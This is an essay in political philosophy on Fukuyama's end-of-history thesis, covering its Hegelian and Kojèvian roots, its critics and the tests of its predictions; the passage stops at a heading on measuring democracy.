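# Fukuyama's End of History as a Precedent for Declaring a Final Political Order

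## What does it mean to say that history has ended?

The end of history is a thesis in political philosophy that liberal democracy may be the last basic form of government humanity will devise. The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed it in 1989, as communist rule in Eastern Europe began to give way. By liberal democracy he meant government that protects individual rights by law and rests on the consent of the governed, which in practice means free elections between several parties.

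The claim reached the public in *The End of History?* (Fukuyama, 1989), an essay in a small Washington journal. It suggested that the close of the Cold War might also be "the end point of mankind's ideological evolution", with Western liberal democracy as "the final form of human government". *The End of History and the Last Man* (Fukuyama, 1992) developed this into a full theory. Fukuyama has been explaining both works ever since, most recently in a memoir, *In the Realm of the Last Man*, published in September 2026. Few declarations that a political order is final have been tested in public for so long, or had an author who kept answering for them.

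### Events and History

Much of the early argument was about the meaning of "history." Readers took it to mean the run of events, and Fukuyama recalls that they cited the fall of the Berlin Wall, the crackdown in Tiananmen Square and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait as proof that history was still going on. He meant something narrower, which he came to write with a capital letter: the development of humanity's basic political ideas and institutions, from tribal societies through theocracies, monarchies and feudal aristocracies to modern democracy. History in this sense ends when no better basic principle of political order remains to be found, even though wars, coups and elections continue.

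In *The Eras of Francis Fukuyama*, a conversation Mounk published in 2026, Fukuyama gave an illustration. Nearly everyone once accepted the rule of kings, and many cultures thought slavery natural. Today hardly anybody defends either. People's sense of what makes a government legitimate has moved in one direction, and the thesis is about whether it has further to go.

The essay makes many concessions that its title does not suggest. Fukuyama wrote that most of the Third World would remain "mired in history" and would be a terrain of conflict for years to come. He did not expect Russia or China to become liberal societies in the foreseeable future, and he thought nationalist violence and terrorism would continue and might grow. The thesis required only that societies stop claiming to represent a different and higher form of life than the liberal one. The 1992 book adds that some countries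 might lapse into theocracy or military dictatorship, and that stable democracies still had serious injustices, which Fukuyama attributed to their failure to carry out liberty and equality fully. He did not claim to be certain, since the essay's title has a question mark and the text allows that new ideologies could appear without warning.

Fukuyama still made a large claim. He held that liberalism had won in the realm of ideas, and that there were strong reasons to expect ideas to govern the material world in the long run. In a passage of his 1992 book, reprinted in the reader *Francis Fukuyama and History's End*, he wrote that countries that failed to democratise would most likely be ruled by colonels or bureaucrats who spoke for one nation only, and that even they would have to justify themselves in democratic language. In the essay, he also forecast less large-scale conflict, because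 it requires large states that are still in History, and he thought such states were disappearing.

Fukuyama said in an interview for Education Week's *The End Of History?* (1989) that he would have to admit he was wrong if old-line Stalinists came back to power in Moscow and somehow got people to believe them. Because he required belief as well as power, a return to dictatorship by force alone would not refute his thesis.

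In the same interview he advised readers to substitute "end of ideological evolution" for "end of history". By 2026 he was telling Mounk's listeners that "end" meant a target or direction, and "history" something like modernisation. If ideological evolution has ended, there is nothing better left to discover, but modernisation could have a direction and still continue past liberal democracy. Both ideas are in the early texts, so Fukuyama did not invent the later one as a retreat, though it is easier to defend. McCarney's early essay on the book, *Shaping Ends*, seems fair to both sides of the quarrel. It judges that the usual reading, on which capitalist democracy has won and history is over, cannot be sustained, but grants that this reading has "some rather obvious textual support".

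### What Fukuyama took from Hegel, Marx and Kojève

The phrase was not Fukuyama's own, and the argument makes little sense without the three thinkers he had it from.

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831) supplied the idea that political life develops and that its development can finish. In Fukuyama's account, Hegel held that people's ideas about government can be understood only in the context of their time, and that each type of society produces contradictions, or conflicts it cannot resolve without becoming a different kind of society. Hegel's chief example is the relation of master and slave. Both want recognition, meaning that they want other people to acknowledge their worth as persons. The slave gets none, and the master gets it only from someone whose humanity he denies, so it is worth little to him. Their dissatisfaction pushes society to another stage. Freedom widens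 across the stages from the few to everyone, and the process stops when a society satisfies the desire for recognition. For Hegel, on this reading, that society was the liberal state, in which citizens recognise one another as equals and the law recognises them all.

Karl Marx kept Hegel's idea that History has a final stage, but he thought History was driven by material interests, which depended on who owned the means of production and who laboured for them. In his account, the last contradiction was between capitalists and workers, and a workers' revolution would resolve it in a classless communist society. Fukuyama agreed that History has a final stage but thought Marx had named the wrong one. In the Education Week interview, he called the search for a socialist stage beyond liberal democracy a detour of about a hundred years that turned out to be a dead end.

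The third thinker, Alexandre Kojève, is by far the least known but influenced the essay most. He was a Russian émigré who taught a seminar on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s. According to Menand (2018), in *Francis Fukuyama Postpones the End of History*, about twenty people enrolled, and the seminar covered a single book, Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit*. Kojève insisted that Hegel had been right to see the end of history in 1806, when Napoleon defeated the Prussian monarchy at the Battle of Jena and brought the French Revolution's principles of liberty and equality into the heart of old Europe. Much remained to be done, since slavery still existed and workers, women and racial minorities had no vote. But Kojève thought the remaining task was to extend these principles, which could not themselves be improved. In his view, the two world wars spread them to more places and forced the leading countries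 to apply them more fully. The final result would be what he called the universal homogeneous state, which recognises everyone equally.

Kojève separates a principle from its application so completely that a century and a half of catastrophe counts only as a delay in applying the principle, or even as a way of spreading it. After 1806, only the appearance of a better principle could count against his view. Fukuyama inherited this problem. A review of his memoir, Hindustan Times' *In the Realm of the Last Man by Francis Fukuyama*, objects that if every authoritarian reversal is a mere pause, the thesis becomes hard to disprove. His remark about the Stalinists partly answers the objection, because it identifies something that could have happened and would have counted against the thesis.

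The Hegelian account does not by itself show that liberal democracy is the final political order. It holds that History ends where recognition is equal and mutual, but showing which system provides that takes separate evidence. Kojève called himself a communist, perhaps mischievously, and as Menand points out, equal recognition could mean communist equality as readily as the liberal kind. Fukuyama acknowledged that he had neither the space nor the ability to defend Hegel's idealism in depth, and wanted only to show that material explanations of politics leave something out. In 1992 he explained at length why he thought liberal democracy in particular satisfies people, basing his argument on economics and recognition.

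### From a Chicago lecture to a best-seller

Kojève's ideas reached Washington through one teacher, Allan Bloom, a classicist who later wrote *The Closing of the American Mind*. Bloom met Kojève in Paris in 1953, studied with him on and off until Kojève's death in 1968, and arranged the first English translation of the Hegel lectures. He taught Fukuyama at Cornell and in 1988 invited him to speak at the University of Chicago in a series titled "The Decline of the West". The New Republic's *Francis Fukuyama's Failures of Imagination* reports that Fukuyama accepted on condition that he could take a more optimistic line.

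Fukuyama gave the lecture in February 1989, when he was thirty-six and an analyst of Soviet foreign policy at RAND, a research organisation with close ties to the American defence department. Two months earlier, Mikhail Gorbachev had told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would no longer intervene in its Eastern European satellites. RAND published the text in February as *Have We Reached the End of History?* (Fukuyama, 1989). It already contains the argument and most of the wording of the famous essay, and its first note announces the essay's forthcoming publication in *The National Interest*, a journal with a circulation of six thousand. By the time the journal printed the essay that summer, months before the Berlin Wall fell in November, Fukuyama had become deputy director of policy planning at the State Department.

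The timing of the essay made Fukuyama look prophetic about Europe, but less so about China. The essay does not mention the killings of June 1989 around Tiananmen Square, and Menand supposes that it was already in production by then. When Education Week asked about the killings that autumn, Fukuyama replied that the events supported him. He said he had never claimed that old party leaders could not shoot students, and that it was striking that a mass movement for democracy had appeared at all.

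*The National Interest* ran six responses alongside the essay. Bloom called it "bold and brilliant". Pierre Hassner, a French scholar of international relations, asked whether Fukuyama had seen the end of history or only the end of a cycle, after which new Caesars and prophets might come. Newspapers took up the debate and named it "endism". In December 1990, the Los Angeles Times' *Does Democratic Wave Signal History's End?* listed the main objections: communism might revive, liberalism might split in unforeseen ways, new ideologies might arise, or Eastern Europe might return to authoritarian rule.

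On 4 September 1989, within weeks of the essay's publication, Charles Powell sent a copy to the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, whom he served as private secretary for foreign affairs. His one-page memo recommended it as enjoyable and not too long, and correctly gave its main point as the end of the great ideological conflicts. But he also told her that, in Fukuyama's view, the whole world was moving "more or less rapidly" towards liberal democratic ideas. The essay is much more cautious. Powell was a sympathetic and careful reader, yet he had turned a claim about which idea was best into a claim that every country was moving quickly towards it.

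A publisher offered Fukuyama $600,000 to expand the essay into a book. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and the book appeared the following year, without the question mark that had been in the essay's title.

### Earlier announcements

Like Kojève and Marx, the American sociologist Daniel Bell said before Fukuyama that the great question of politics had an answer. In *The End of Ideology* (1960), he argued that the grand political doctrines of the nineteenth century had lost their hold on Western intellectuals, who broadly agreed on a welfare state and a mixed economy. Fukuyama distinguishes his view from this one on his first page, where he says that the century was closing with an outright victory for economic and political liberalism, not with an "end of ideology" or a convergence of capitalism and socialism.

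| Who, and when | What he took to be final | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Hegel, as Kojève read him, 1806 | The principles of liberty and equality, victorious at Jena | Napoleon fell and monarchs returned; fascism and communism later claimed to surpass liberalism; over two centuries the principles spread widely |
| Marx, mid-nineteenth century | A future communist society without classes | Communist parties took power in Russia, China and elsewhere; none produced a classless society, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 |
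| Bell, 1960 | The Western settlement of welfare state and mixed economy, with the old ideologies exhausted | Student radicals revived Marxism in the 1960s; in the 1980s American and British governments turned against the settlement from the right |
| Kojève, after 1945 | The prosperous states of Western Europe, or at times the "American way of life" | The Cold War went on for four decades; the Common Market grew into the European Union; Kojève himself came to doubt that history had ended, on the evidence of Japan |

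These four examples were chosen, so they cannot show how often such announcements fail. Nobody has a full list, and the ones people remember may well be those that later looked foolish. The four are also not independent, since Marx and Kojève both worked from Hegel. It is also unclear what counts as failure. Hegel was wrong by 1815 if the test is whether the order of 1806 survived, but he may still be right if the test is whether anyone has found a better principle than liberty and equality.

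### Three meanings of "final"

That last difficulty comes from the word "final", which can mean at least three things when it describes a political order.

To say that history has ended can mean that the existing political order rests on the best principle available. This is a judgement of merit, and it is mainly what Fukuyama meant. Facts matter to this judgement, because a principle that always produced poverty or civil war would not be the best one, but a coup in a single country is barely evidence against it. To refute it, a critic has to produce a better principle or show that liberal democracy contains a contradiction that some other order would resolve.

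Saying that history has ended can also mean that societies tend to arrive at a particular political order. This is a claim about trends over decades, and ordinary evidence can count for or against it. Fukuyama also makes this claim when he asks whether History will "eventually lead the greater part of humanity to liberal democracy" and answers yes.

It can also mean that the order, once reached, cannot be lost. Fukuyama generally denied this. His 1992 book allows for relapse, and Dalmia published the first half of a long interview with him under the title "End of History Doesn't Mean Civil Rights Gains Can't Be Lost" (the second half is *Liberal Democracy Will Revive Because There Is No Better Alternative*). But he was not perfectly consistent. In the 1989 essay he claimed permanence for liberal institutions in Japan, writing that their successful grafting onto native traditions "guarantees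 their survival in the long run".

None of these claims follows from another. The best principle might be one that few societies ever manage to adopt. Most societies might arrive at an order that is easy to destroy. And a tyranny that nobody could overthrow would be permanent, even if it rested on a bad principle and no other society was moving towards it.

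## Why did Fukuyama conclude that liberal democracy was the final form?

Fukuyama argued for two of these claims: that liberal democracy rests on the best principle, and that societies tend to arrive at it. In 1989 he argued mainly by elimination, reasoning that liberal democracy was probably the best system because every serious rival had failed. In 1992 he added a theory that the growth of science and the human wish for recognition move societies towards liberal democracy. The earlier argument is simpler but has a large gap, which much of the book seems to be trying to fill.

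### The argument by elimination

In the third part of his 1989 essay, *The End of History?*, Fukuyama asked whether human life contains any fundamental contradiction that modern liberalism cannot resolve and that some other political and economic system could. By this test, poverty or loneliness in a liberal country counts against liberal democracy only if liberal societies cannot solve it and another kind of society could.

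Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. One type of society gives way to another when it contains a contradiction that it cannot resolve and the other can.
2. Such a contradiction shows itself in a rival ideology with important political forces behind it.
3. The previous century had produced two rivals of this kind, fascism and communism, and both had failed as ideas.
4. The two remaining candidates, religion and nationalism, offered no general alternative to liberalism.
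5. So liberal democracy had no serious rival left.
6. So liberal democracy may well be the final form of government.

Fukuyama's argument depends heavily on counting only important political forces as challengers to liberalism. He said that he did not have to answer "every crackpot messiah around the world", and that strange thoughts in Albania or Burkina Faso mattered very little for his purposes. Some filter is reasonable, because almost any idea has a believer somewhere, but this one admits only ideas that have already succeeded. When Marx and Engels published the *Communist Manifesto* in 1848, the first communist government was still almost seventy years away. An observer who applied Fukuyama's filter that year would have ignored communism, which Fukuyama later called the more serious of liberalism's two challengers.

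Fascists regarded liberal societies as weak, materialistic and lacking in community, and thought that only a strong state could fix these faults, by forging a new people out of an exclusive nation. Fukuyama argued that fascism lost its appeal because it failed, not because people found it morally repulsive, since many had been willing to endorse it while it seemed likely to prevail. National expansion meant endless conflict and eventually disastrous defeat, as the ruins of Berlin and Hiroshima showed. Movements that had copied the German and Japanese examples then withered, including Juan Perón's in Argentina.

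This is a better reason than the fascists' military defeat alone, because it ties that defeat to what they believed. But it applies only to fascists who set out to conquer their neighbours. A nationalist dictatorship that stayed inside its borders might never face armies like those that destroyed Hitler's. The defeat also did not supply the community that fascists said liberal life lacked. Later in the essay, Fukuyama himself noted that Soviet ultranationalists believed passionately in their cause, and he suspected that the fascist alternative had not "played itself out entirely there".

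Fukuyama spent longer on communism because Marx had identified a specific contradiction, between capitalists and workers. Fukuyama replied that the West had resolved it. He granted that the gap between rich and poor in the United States had grown. But he considered American law and society fundamentally egalitarian, and he attributed inequality mostly to the cultural and social characteristics that particular groups had inherited from premodern conditions. He argued that Black poverty was a legacy of slavery and racism, not a product of liberalism. As evidence that the class question had faded, he cited shrinking communist parties in Europe, conservative victories from Britain to Japan, and intellectuals who no longer believed that anyone needed to overthrow bourgeois society.

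For evidence outside the West, Fukuyama looked to what communist governments were doing. China's leaders had begun to break up the collective farms in 1978, and grain output doubled in five years. At most a fifth of the Chinese economy operated through markets, and the party showed no sign of giving up power, but Fukuyama thought China could no longer inspire revolutionaries elsewhere. In the Soviet Union, Gorbachev had let people say openly that socialism had failed there. Fukuyama reasoned that anyone who wanted to restore authority in Moscow would need a new ideology, and he saw none emerging.

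The evidence from China and Russia was good, since it came from people who had every reason to hide it. Fukuyama's treatment of inequality in America is weaker. He blamed it on a principle that Americans had not fully applied, and he explained ethnic conflict in the same way. Many communists made the same excuse for Stalin's Soviet Union. One way to test the excuse is to see what happens as a society applies its principles more fully. If the problem shrinks, incomplete application was at fault, but if it grows, the principles themselves are at fault. Fukuyama did not apply this test to economic inequality, which by his own account had been growing while free-market parties were winning elections.

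Fukuyama conceded "the emptiness at the core of liberalism" and was inclined to see the revival of religious fundamentalism as a sign of unhappiness with it, but he doubted that politics could provide a remedy. He argued that liberalism arose because religious societies, having failed to agree on the nature of the good life, could not provide even peace and stability. Only Islam, he thought, still offered a theocratic state as an alternative, and it had little appeal for non-Muslims. In the extracts from his 1992 book included in *Francis Fukuyama and History's End*, he accepted that Islam was a coherent ideology and potentially open to everyone, but observed that it was winning back lapsed believers without attracting young people in Berlin, Tokyo or Moscow.

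Nationalism failed his test because most nationalists have no programme beyond independence from some other people. Once independent, they can organise their society on liberal, socialist or any other lines. Only a worked-out doctrine such as National Socialism competes with liberalism directly, and that doctrine had already lost. Fukuyama thought that much of the tension in nationalist conflicts came from peoples having to live under governments they had not chosen, so more liberalism would ease it.

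By this standard, even a large, violent and long-lived movement does not count unless its followers say how people everywhere should live. That is fair for a claim about the best principle, since many local loyalties do not add up to a better one, but less fair for a claim about where societies are heading. Liberal democracy could lose ground in one country after another to regimes that shared nothing except not being liberal. The political scientist Joseph Nye described something like this in a 1999 symposium, Mansfield, Wilson and colleagues' *Responses to Fukuyama*. He thought Fukuyama's ideas still looked viable after ten years. He wrote that liberal capitalism no longer had one single competitor, and that the main response to it came from a diverse set of identities loosely called nationalism.

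### From "no rival is left" to "no rival can arise"

Even if Fukuyama was right to dismiss all four, this shows only that liberal democracy had no serious rival in 1989, not that it would never have one. Elimination proves a conclusion only when the list of candidates is complete, and Fukuyama's list covered the ideologies that had so far won the backing of large movements or states. At the end of his survey, he acknowledged that it was "impossible to rule out the sudden appearance of new ideologies", or of contradictions in liberal society that nobody had yet recognised. He then made the more modest claim that the basic principles of political organisation had not advanced very far since 1806.

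That observation has some force, because many clever and powerful people had tried to improve on liberty and equality over those 180 years, and Fukuyama could fairly say that none had succeeded. But the lack of a new challenger in 1989 could also have been a temporary gap. Fukuyama found two major challenges in a century. If challengers appeared at random at that average rate, the chance of a century without a new one would be e⁻², or about 14 per cent. Two cases are far too few to establish a rate, and since both challengers lost, a third might lose too. Even so, we would expect occasional gaps between challengers if nothing had ended, and in 1989 this one had barely begun.

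Samuel Huntington, a political scientist who had taught Fukuyama, pressed this point in the next issue of *The National Interest*. In *The Errors of Endism*, Huntington (1989) used "endism" to describe several hopeful beliefs then in fashion: that the Cold War was over, that war between developed states was over and, in Fukuyama's more extreme version, that history was over. He agreed that communism had lost its appeal but denied, for four reasons, that the global triumph of liberalism followed from this.

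One of Huntington's objections was that dead ideologies can revive. Free-market economics had few defenders between the 1940s and the 1960s, but by the 1980s it dominated policy. Social scientists after the war had also expected modernisation to do away with religion and nationalism, and both came back. Fukuyama has a reasonable reply about communism, since two very large states had tried it for decades and their own rulers were losing faith in it. Huntington's economic example also slightly weakens his objection, because the doctrine that revived was a liberal one.

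Huntington's next reason was that people who share a creed still fight over it. Nearly everyone in Europe was Christian in 1500, yet Protestants and Catholics killed each other for the next century and a half. Fukuyama answered a milder form of this worry in *After the "end of history"*, a 2006 afterword to a new edition of his book. He granted that liberty and equality are in perpetual tension, because increasing equality takes a powerful state and unlimited liberty breeds inequality. Europeans lean toward equality and Americans toward liberty, but he called these differences of degree, not principle.

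That seems right about Europe and America, but Fukuyama's own history suggests that Huntington had a larger point. In the same afterword, Fukuyama explains secular politics as a lesson Europeans learned from the wars after the Reformation. A quarrel among Christians over how to be Christian therefore helped produce a new political principle that none of the parties had set out to find. A quarrel among liberals over what liberty and equality require could also produce a new principle.

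Huntington also expected people to invent new ideologies. New problems would call for new doctrines, and groups that wanted power would look for beliefs that justified giving it to them. Intellectuals and bureaucrats had found communism useful in this way, and he thought they would find something else. Fukuyama had already conceded that this was possible. He could reply that Huntington had not named the new doctrine, and so had not identified a better principle than liberal democracy.

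Finally, Huntington doubted that liberal democracy had triumphed at all. He saw little sign that Russia and China had accepted it, and he thought that societies were turning back to their own traditions, a view he later developed into his theory of a clash of civilizations. Fukuyama's argument required only that Russia and China stop claiming to represent a higher form of society, not that they become liberal. In his 2006 afterword, he replied to the point about traditions. He agreed that modern democracy grew out of Christian Europe, but said that the scientific method did too, and that Asians and Africans could use it just as well once Europeans had invented it.

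The comparison shows that an idea can apply beyond the place where it began, but not that liberal democracy does. A vaccine works whatever the patient thinks of it, while a court or parliament works only if most people are willing to accept its decisions when they lose.

Huntington also taunted Fukuyama for sounding like Marx. He thought Fukuyama's final state, in which "all human needs are satisfied" and only technical problems remain, resembled Marx's communist society, and he concluded that Marxism had survived in the argument meant to refute it. Fukuyama never hid where the idea came from. But unlike Marx, who described a society that nobody had seen, Fukuyama described one in which hundreds of millions of people already lived, so readers could check his claims.

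Huntington's most general complaint was that endists overestimate how well anyone can predict history. He recalled that fifteen years earlier experts were explaining why authoritarian rule had to prevail in the Third World, and that five years earlier hardly anyone had foreseen how far the Soviet Union would change. He added that a mistaken belief in decline does little harm because it prompts people to reform, whereas a mistaken belief that the struggle is over makes them complacent. This second point gives politicians a reason for caution but doesn't settle whether Fukuyama was wrong.

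Adam Garfinkle, a former executive editor of *The National Interest*, considers Huntington's reply prophetic, especially about Russia and China. But Garfinkle also notes in *Huntington's "Errors of Endism" at Thirty* (2019) that Huntington never asked whether liberal democracy could last forever once it had won. Huntington told him in the 1990s that a first draft had taken up the more philosophical issues, but that most of this had been cut. In *A Reply to My Critics*, written in the winter of 1989–90, Fukuyama judged that none of the first objections was decisive, and that his critics had never made the ones that might have been.

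### The two engines

To close the gap, Fukuyama needed a reason to expect that future rivals would fail as well. The 1992 book offers two, which work together like a pair of engines. The steps are these:

1. Scientific knowledge accumulates, and societies do not forget it.
2. States that may have to fight must adopt modern technology, along with the schools, cities and central administration that it requires.
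3. Technology also makes ever-growing wealth possible. Nearly everyone wants this, and beyond a certain level only market economies can supply it.
4. Economic growth creates an educated middle class that owns property.
5. People want recognition of their worth as well as goods, and education and prosperity bring this want to the surface.
6. An unequal society cannot satisfy the want, even in those at the top.
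7. Liberal democracy satisfies it, because citizens there recognise one another as equals and the law gives each of them the same rights.
8. So modernising societies tend towards liberal democracy, and once there they have no reason to move on.

Fukuyama began with natural science because almost everyone agrees that it is cumulative and moves in one direction. It affects all societies in similar ways. A state that ignores modern weapons risks conquest, so even rulers who dislike modern life have to modernise in self-defence. Japan did so after 1868 and defeated Russia in 1905. The Ottoman Empire tried under similar pressure with much less success, so the pressure explains why governments try to modernise better than it explains whether they succeed. Countries that succeed come to look alike. They centralise the state, move people into cities, educate everyone and replace tribe and family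 with organisations that select people by ability.

Fukuyama thought the same process favoured capitalism. Soviet planners had reached roughly the level of industry that Europe had in the 1950s. In his view they could not go further, because later growth depends on information and innovation, which central planning handles badly.

This was a change of emphasis from the 1989 essay, in which Fukuyama had made fun of people who explain politics by material interests. He borrowed an example from the sociologist Max Weber, who described how employers in traditional peasant communities raised the rate for piecework and sometimes found that the peasants worked less, because they could earn their usual sum sooner and preferred the free time. Fukuyama also asked why communist governments gave up on central planning only in the 1980s, when its defects had been obvious for thirty or forty years. He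 answered that their leaders had changed their minds. The question is still a good challenge to the first engine. If a government can ignore obvious economic failure for decades, then economic pressure works slowly and only through what rulers believe.

Another difficulty is that military competition pushes states to modernise only while they fear war. Fukuyama expected large-scale war to fade as more large states reached the end of History. If he was right, the pressure to modernise would weaken as well. The desire for wealth would remain, but a government that feared no neighbour could more easily decide that it had enough.

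Fukuyama recognised that science and economic growth could not fully explain why history would end in liberal democracy. They lead to a rich, educated, industrial society, but there is no economic reason why such a society must be free. The United States became a democracy in 1776, before it industrialised. Bismarck's Germany industrialised under an authoritarian government, and in 1992 Singapore was rich without being a liberal democracy. Some dictatorships even grew faster than democracies could. Fukuyama wrote that if people cared only about goods and sensible ways of getting them, they would have been content in Franco's Spain or in South Korea under the generals.

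Fukuyama thought that economic growth helps democracy. He restated the case in the 2006 afterword, saying that a country with an income of about $6,000 a head is usually no longer agricultural and has a propertied middle class, better schools and many private associations, all of which create a demand for political participation. He denied that this made democracy inevitable. A middle class can prefer order to elections, particularly if it is afraid of the poor, and nothing in the economic argument rules that out. He needed another explanation for why comfortable people would ask for a vote.

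Fukuyama traced the demand for recognition to *thymos*, or spiritedness, which Plato described as one of three parts of the soul. Of the other two, one desires things and the other works out how to get them. People think they have a certain worth. They feel anger when others treat them as worth less, shame when they fail to live up to it, and pride when others value them correctly. Fukuyama coined names for two forms of this demand: isothymia, the wish to be recognized as an equal, and megalothymia, the wish to be recognized as a superior.

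Hegel's master and slave both fail to satisfy this wish. In the version Fukuyama took from Hegel, History begins when two people fight to the death for prestige alone. One comes to fear death more than disgrace and submits as the other's slave.

Equal rights are supposed to satisfy both master and slave. In Fukuyama's account, the American and French revolutions made the former slaves their own masters and gave them the recognition they had lacked. The former master no longer stands above anyone, but the people who recognize him are now free, so their respect is worth having. Hobbes and Locke had treated rights largely as a means to safety and wealth, but in the Hegelian view people want rights for their own sake, because having them means counting as a person.

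Fukuyama argued that once every person both gives and receives recognition, it cannot be extended to anyone else. He therefore held, with Hegel, that no further progress of this kind was possible. This argument for finality does not depend on any list of rivals to liberal democracy.

For that to work, two more things have to be true. The wish for recognition must be what drives political change, so that nothing pushes society to change further once people have it. And equal standing before the law must be enough to satisfy them. Huntington discussed neither assumption because he wrote before the book came out. Two other critics came closer to addressing them.

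### The historian and the philosopher

In the 1999 symposium, the historian Gertrude Himmelfarb objected to Fukuyama's whole enterprise. She recalled a lecture she heard as a first-year student, shortly after the Second World War began. The speaker, a distinguished expert on nationalism and a refugee from Germany, assured the audience that they were witnessing nationalism's last gasp. She also told of the French historian Fernand Braudel, who was in a German prison camp when he worked out his theory that slow forces such as geography and population shape history. Braudel later admitted that he had needed to believe this to bear the news. Himmelfarb thought Fukuyama was in the same tradition, seeing war in the Balkans, religious fundamentalism and Russia's troubles as blips.

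Fukuyama had anticipated this reply on the first page of his essay. He complained that commentators with no theory of what is essential and what is accidental in history would announce a new era of conflict as soon as somebody removed Gorbachev or a new ayatollah appeared. He was right that interpreting events requires such a theory, because a historian without one will treat every headline as equally important.

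But the refugee professor had a theory too, and it led him to dismiss the force that was destroying Europe. Himmelfarb's story shows the danger of using a theory to decide which facts can count against it. Fukuyama is open to this charge when he blames the failures of liberal societies on incomplete liberalism, but less so when he says in advance what a real rival would look like, because critics can then look for one.

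Harvey Mansfield, a political philosopher at Harvard, opened his comment in the symposium by calling the end of history an overinterpretation of the fall of communism. He did not explain why, but presumably he meant that Soviet communism collapsed in good part because of its own faults, such as its planned economy and its refusal to let people criticise it. The collapse is good evidence of those faults, but much weaker evidence that liberal democracy has none that will one day bring it down too.

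The best answer is in the introduction to Fukuyama's 1992 book, where he insisted that the book was not an account of the end of the Cold War and treated communism as one case in a larger pattern. Over the previous two decades, strong governments, both communist and right-wing military, had been failing in Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Asia. Soviet planning alone cannot explain the fall of Brazil's military government. Perhaps these different dictatorships shared a weakness, and Fukuyama suggested that it was their failure to treat people as adults.

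This broadens the evidence and makes Mansfield's charge harder to sustain as it stands, but does not refute it. The dictatorships all failed in the same quarter-century, when the richest and most powerful countries were liberal democracies that rewarded others for imitating them, so their failures cannot be counted as independent tests. Fukuyama also admitted that some of the dictatorships had not given way to stable democracies.

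### Does equal recognition satisfy human nature?

Mansfield's deeper objection was that Hegelian recognition could not satisfy anyone, because people need something above them to admire and strive for, and an equal is not above them. Hegel's master raises a similar problem. He fought to be superior, so although equality offered by free people may be worth more than a slave's homage, it is not what he wanted, and a person with strong megalothymia might well refuse it. Fukuyama knew this, and he devoted the last part of the book to the discontents of people who live in a society of equals.

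The satisfaction that equal rights bring may also not last. Garfinkle quotes Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of American democracy, who noticed that people overlook great inequalities where inequality is the norm but notice the smallest ones where everyone is nearly equal, so they want equality more as they get more of it. If Tocqueville was right, equal rights would reduce the demand for recognition for a while and then increase it.

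Fukuyama's account of how democracies work makes it harder still to say that equal rights are enough to satisfy people. He called religious and national recognition less rational than the liberal kind because they rest on arbitrary divisions between people. Yet he also wrote that democracy needs citizens who take an irrational pride in their institutions and are attached to small communities, which often have a religious or ethnic basis. By that reasoning, universal recognition satisfies people only if they also have some of the partial kinds it was supposed to replace. McCarney thinks the book's deeper logic conflicts with its official doctrine, and that the conflict becomes more pressing towards the end.

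The anthropologist Robin Fox found a more basic contradiction. In 1989 Fukuyama had praised Hegel for seeing human beings as products of their time and place, without a fixed nature. But his argument needs *thymos* to be a fixed part of human nature, because it is supposed to have driven History from the first battle to the French Revolution. Fox accused him in the 1999 symposium of trying to have it both ways. If people change with their circumstances, a new kind of society may give them new wants, and no arrangement can satisfy them for good. If their nature is fixed, somebody has to find out what it contains, and Fox saw no reason to stop at *thymos*. He pointed out that chimpanzees also compete for status, and that human beings evolved over millions of years, of which written history covers only the last few thousand.

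By 1999 Fukuyama had decided that human nature is fixed. This is the better choice for him because it at least makes finality possible, but it turns his thesis into a claim about human psychology that he would have to support with evidence. He had some evidence from South Korea, where the middle class had found military rule intolerable while democratic Japan was next door. In the 2006 afterword, he also pointed out that millions of people "vote with their feet" every year by moving to rich democracies. Migration is weaker evidence than it seems, because migrants may be coming for the wages, and he says in the same passage that the desire for development is much more widespread than the desire for democracy.

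South Korea is better evidence. It shows that people who lack equal rights will demand them, sometimes at great risk. But Fukuyama's conclusion depends on people staying satisfied with equal rights once they have them. To show that, he would have had to study citizens who had grown old with equal rights, and there were not many in 1992. He named the United States, France and Switzerland as examples of stable democracy, but Black citizens in the American South had been able to vote freely for less than thirty years, French women had been voting for less than fifty, and Swiss women had gained the vote in national elections only in 1971.

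## Has liberal democracy spread and lasted as the thesis predicts?

Researchers can now examine more than thirty years of elections, coups and court battles since Fukuyama published his book in 1992. This record provides much better evidence about whether societies tend towards liberal democracy and keep it than about whether its principles are the best.

### What would count against the thesis

The standard in the 1989 essay is easy to meet, since even a world full of corrupt dictatorships would have met it as long as none of them claimed to represent a higher form of life than the liberal one.

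Fukuyama makes a stronger claim in the 1992 book, which describes forces that push societies towards liberal democracy. In the 2006 afterword, he called this view of history "only weakly deterministic", unlike Marxism-Leninism. He expected more democracy at the end of the process than at the beginning, but thought leaders and voters would decide much of what happened along the way.

A weak tendency can still be real, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it. But doctors can say how much smoking raises the risk. Fukuyama never estimated how much modernisation raises the chance of democracy, or said how long a reversal would have to last before he gave up the claim. His supporters can also always reply that the process isn't over, because he set no date for its end.

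In *Specters of Marx* (1993), the French philosopher Jacques Derrida made the broader complaint that Fukuyama treated liberal democracy as a fact or as an ideal, whichever suited him. In Derrida's account, Fukuyama counted the fall of a dictatorship as evidence for his thesis, but when liberal countries went to war or left people in poverty, he said they had fallen short of an ideal that was still sound. Derrida compared this to preaching a gospel. He countered with ten "plagues" of the world after the Cold War, including unemployment, homelessness, foreign debt, the arms trade and ethnic war, and claimed that violence, inequality and famine had never before afflicted so many people.

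Derrida's list of ten plagues is weaker evidence against Fukuyama's thesis than Derrida thought. He counted people in absolute numbers, and the world's population had more than doubled since 1950, so the number of people suffering could rise while their share of the population fell. Fukuyama could also point out that Derrida offered no other political order that would cure the plagues.

The complaint about method is better. It is reasonable to hold an ideal and also make a prediction about it. A doctor might think that a treatment is the best available and predict that most hospitals will adopt it. If one hospital botches the treatment, that is poor evidence against the treatment. But if hospitals are giving it up, that counts against the doctor's prediction, and the doctor can't defend the prediction by saying that the treatment still works when done properly. Fukuyama sometimes defended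 his predictions this way. They should be judged as predictions, without using arguments about the ideal to excuse them.

Fukuyama's theory supports two testable predictions. The first is that the share of countries and people under liberal democracy will grow over several decades. If that share fell below its 1989 level and stayed there for a generation, that would count heavily against him. The second is that rich liberal democracies will remain liberal democracies. Fukuyama did not put it quite that way, but his argument depends on it, because he held that people with prosperity and equal recognition have no reason to seek another system. A few clear breakdowns in such countries would put this prediction in doubt.

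### How researchers measure democracy

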